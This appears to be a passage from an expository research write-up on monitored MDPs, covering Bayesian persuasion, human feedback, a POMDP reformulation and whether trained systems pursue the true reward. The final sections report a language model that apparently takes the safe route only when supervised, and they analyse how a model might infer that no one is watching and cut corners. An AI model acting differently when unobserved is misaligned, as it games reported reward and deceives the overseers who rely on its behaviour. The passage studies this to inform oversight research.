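In their first paper, Parisi and colleagues call Mon-MDPs a kind of partial monitoring problem, but their *Beyond Optimism* describes partial monitoring as one of the areas that Mon-MDPs cover. Strictly, neither contains the other. Partial monitoring has no changing states, but its feedback can be any signal, including one that reveals what a different action would have earned. A Mon-MDP's monitor reports only on the action the agent took.

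**Bayesian persuasion** covers supervisors who have their own goals. Suppose vacuuming a rug earns +1 if the rug is sturdy and −1 if it is delicate, and the robot believes that 30% of rugs are sturdy. Without more information, it never vacuums. An owner who wants every rug vacuumed could install a sensor that labels all sturdy rugs "sturdy" and also 40% of the delicate ones. The sensor then labels 58% of rugs "sturdy", and about 52% of those are sturdy (0.3/0.58), so the robot vacuums all of them even if it knows exactly how the sensor works. A Mon-MDP could include a misleading sensor as a fixed process, but it contains no goals for the owner, so it couldn't predict how the owner would reset the sensor if the robot became more cautious.

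**Learning from human feedback** may not involve a hidden reward. Parisi and colleagues note that in most such work, either the person supplies the only reward or the agent always sees a reward and the person adds guidance. A Mon-MDP requires a reward that exists even when nobody reports it. It is doubtful that one exists for a task such as arranging flowers, where the only standard is one person's taste and that person might judge the same arrangement differently tomorrow. If the judgment depends on the person's mood, r^e depends on the monitor's state, which the model rules out.

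### Rewriting the model as a partially observable problem

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observations that may only hint at the true state. A modeller who has a prior, meaning a probability for each possible reward function, can turn a Mon-MDP with unknown rewards into a POMDP:

1. The state becomes (s^e, s^m, θ), where θ is the complete list of environment reward distributions. The prior determines θ at the start, and it never changes.
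2. The actions stay the same, and s^e and s^m follow the same transitions as before.
3. The agent observes s^e, s^m, the proxy reward and the monitor reward, but never θ.
4. The reward to maximise is r^e + r^m. The agent need not observe it.

After each step, the agent updates its belief b about θ with Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(r̂^e | θ, s, a)

If the chance that the monitor returns ⊥ doesn't depend on the size of the reward, ⊥ is equally likely under every θ, so the agent's belief stays the same. Schulze and Evans use this rule for active reinforcement learning and treat the agent's belief as part of the state, which gives an ordinary but very large MDP. With a selective monitor, the agent has to update on ⊥.

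Under an optimal policy for this POMDP, the agent asks for a report exactly when the report's value outweighs the penalty for requesting it, so the agent needs no separate rule for exploring. The framework can also represent a supervisor whose state is hidden, since the modeller can leave s^m out of the observations.

The main drawback is that the problem becomes much harder to solve. The 3×3 Button grid has 36 environment rewards. If each could be −10, 0 or 1, there would be 3³⁶ (about 1.5 × 10¹⁷) possible reward functions, whereas a reward model needs a table of only 36 averages. Even bandits are difficult to solve this way. Krueger and colleagues calculate that with K actions whose rewards are 0 or 1, the number of possible beliefs grows like n^(2K) over n rounds, which is on the order of 10¹⁶ for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

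Schulze and Evans adapted a standard approximate planning method, which evaluates actions by simulating possible futures, and found that an agent using it asked for far too few rewards. The simulated agent didn't learn from the answers, so asking looked worthless. Letting the simulated agent learn during each simulation improved the results substantially.

Rewriting the model also removes the distinction between solvable and unsolvable tasks, because the prior supplies an average value for every reward, including those the agent can never see. A robot may enter an unmonitored cellar if the designer's prior gives it an average reward of +0.1, but at −0.1 the robot will stay out unless the cellar leads somewhere useful. Each policy is optimal under its own prior, and no amount of experience will show which prior was better, a limit that the original formulation makes explicit.

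### Do trained systems pursue the true reward?

A Mon-MDP defines good behaviour by the true environment reward, but a trained system may not pursue that reward, because most learning algorithms maximise the numbers they receive. A reward model makes the two goals match if the monitor is truthful and the agent has seen enough rewards.

Çağatan and Zhao's experiments with language models offer some evidence about current systems. In their text version of the absent-supervisor test, the largest model they trained on the reported reward probably learned to take the safe route when supervised and the short route when unsupervised.

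An optimal policy in a Mon-MDP wouldn't show this difference, because the safe route has the higher true return whether or not anyone is watching. A system that learned to maximise reported reward would show it, because reported reward leaves out the penalty on the short route when the supervisor is absent. The Mon-MDP therefore describes the situation correctly, but predicting the difference requires an added assumption about how the system learns.

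This pattern can also arise without learning. Leike and colleagues compare their test to the scandal in which some diesel cars behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

In this grid, the agent can see whether the supervisor is present, but a deployed language model might have to infer from the wording of a request whether anyone will check its work, and it could be wrong. If it maximised reported reward and put the chance of supervision at b, it would take the short route whenever b was below 20%, even if a supervisor was present. A Mon-MDP with hidden monitor states can represent this mistake, but a standard one can't, because its agent always sees the monitor's state.

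The experiments on Mon-MDPs provide little evidence about human supervision. Parisi, Kazemipour, Mohammedalamen and their colleagues all used small simulated grid worlds, none larger than 10×10, with programmed monitors instead of people. Mohammedalamen and Bowling acknowledge a gap between this research and the real-world tasks that motivated it, and present their neural-network experiments as a first step towards closing it. A more direct test would train a system with a human supervisor who is sometimes away, reports honestly and attaches no penalty to monitoring. The theory predicts that if the system uses a reward model and has seen enough rewards, it has nothing to gain by behaving differently when the supervisor leaves.
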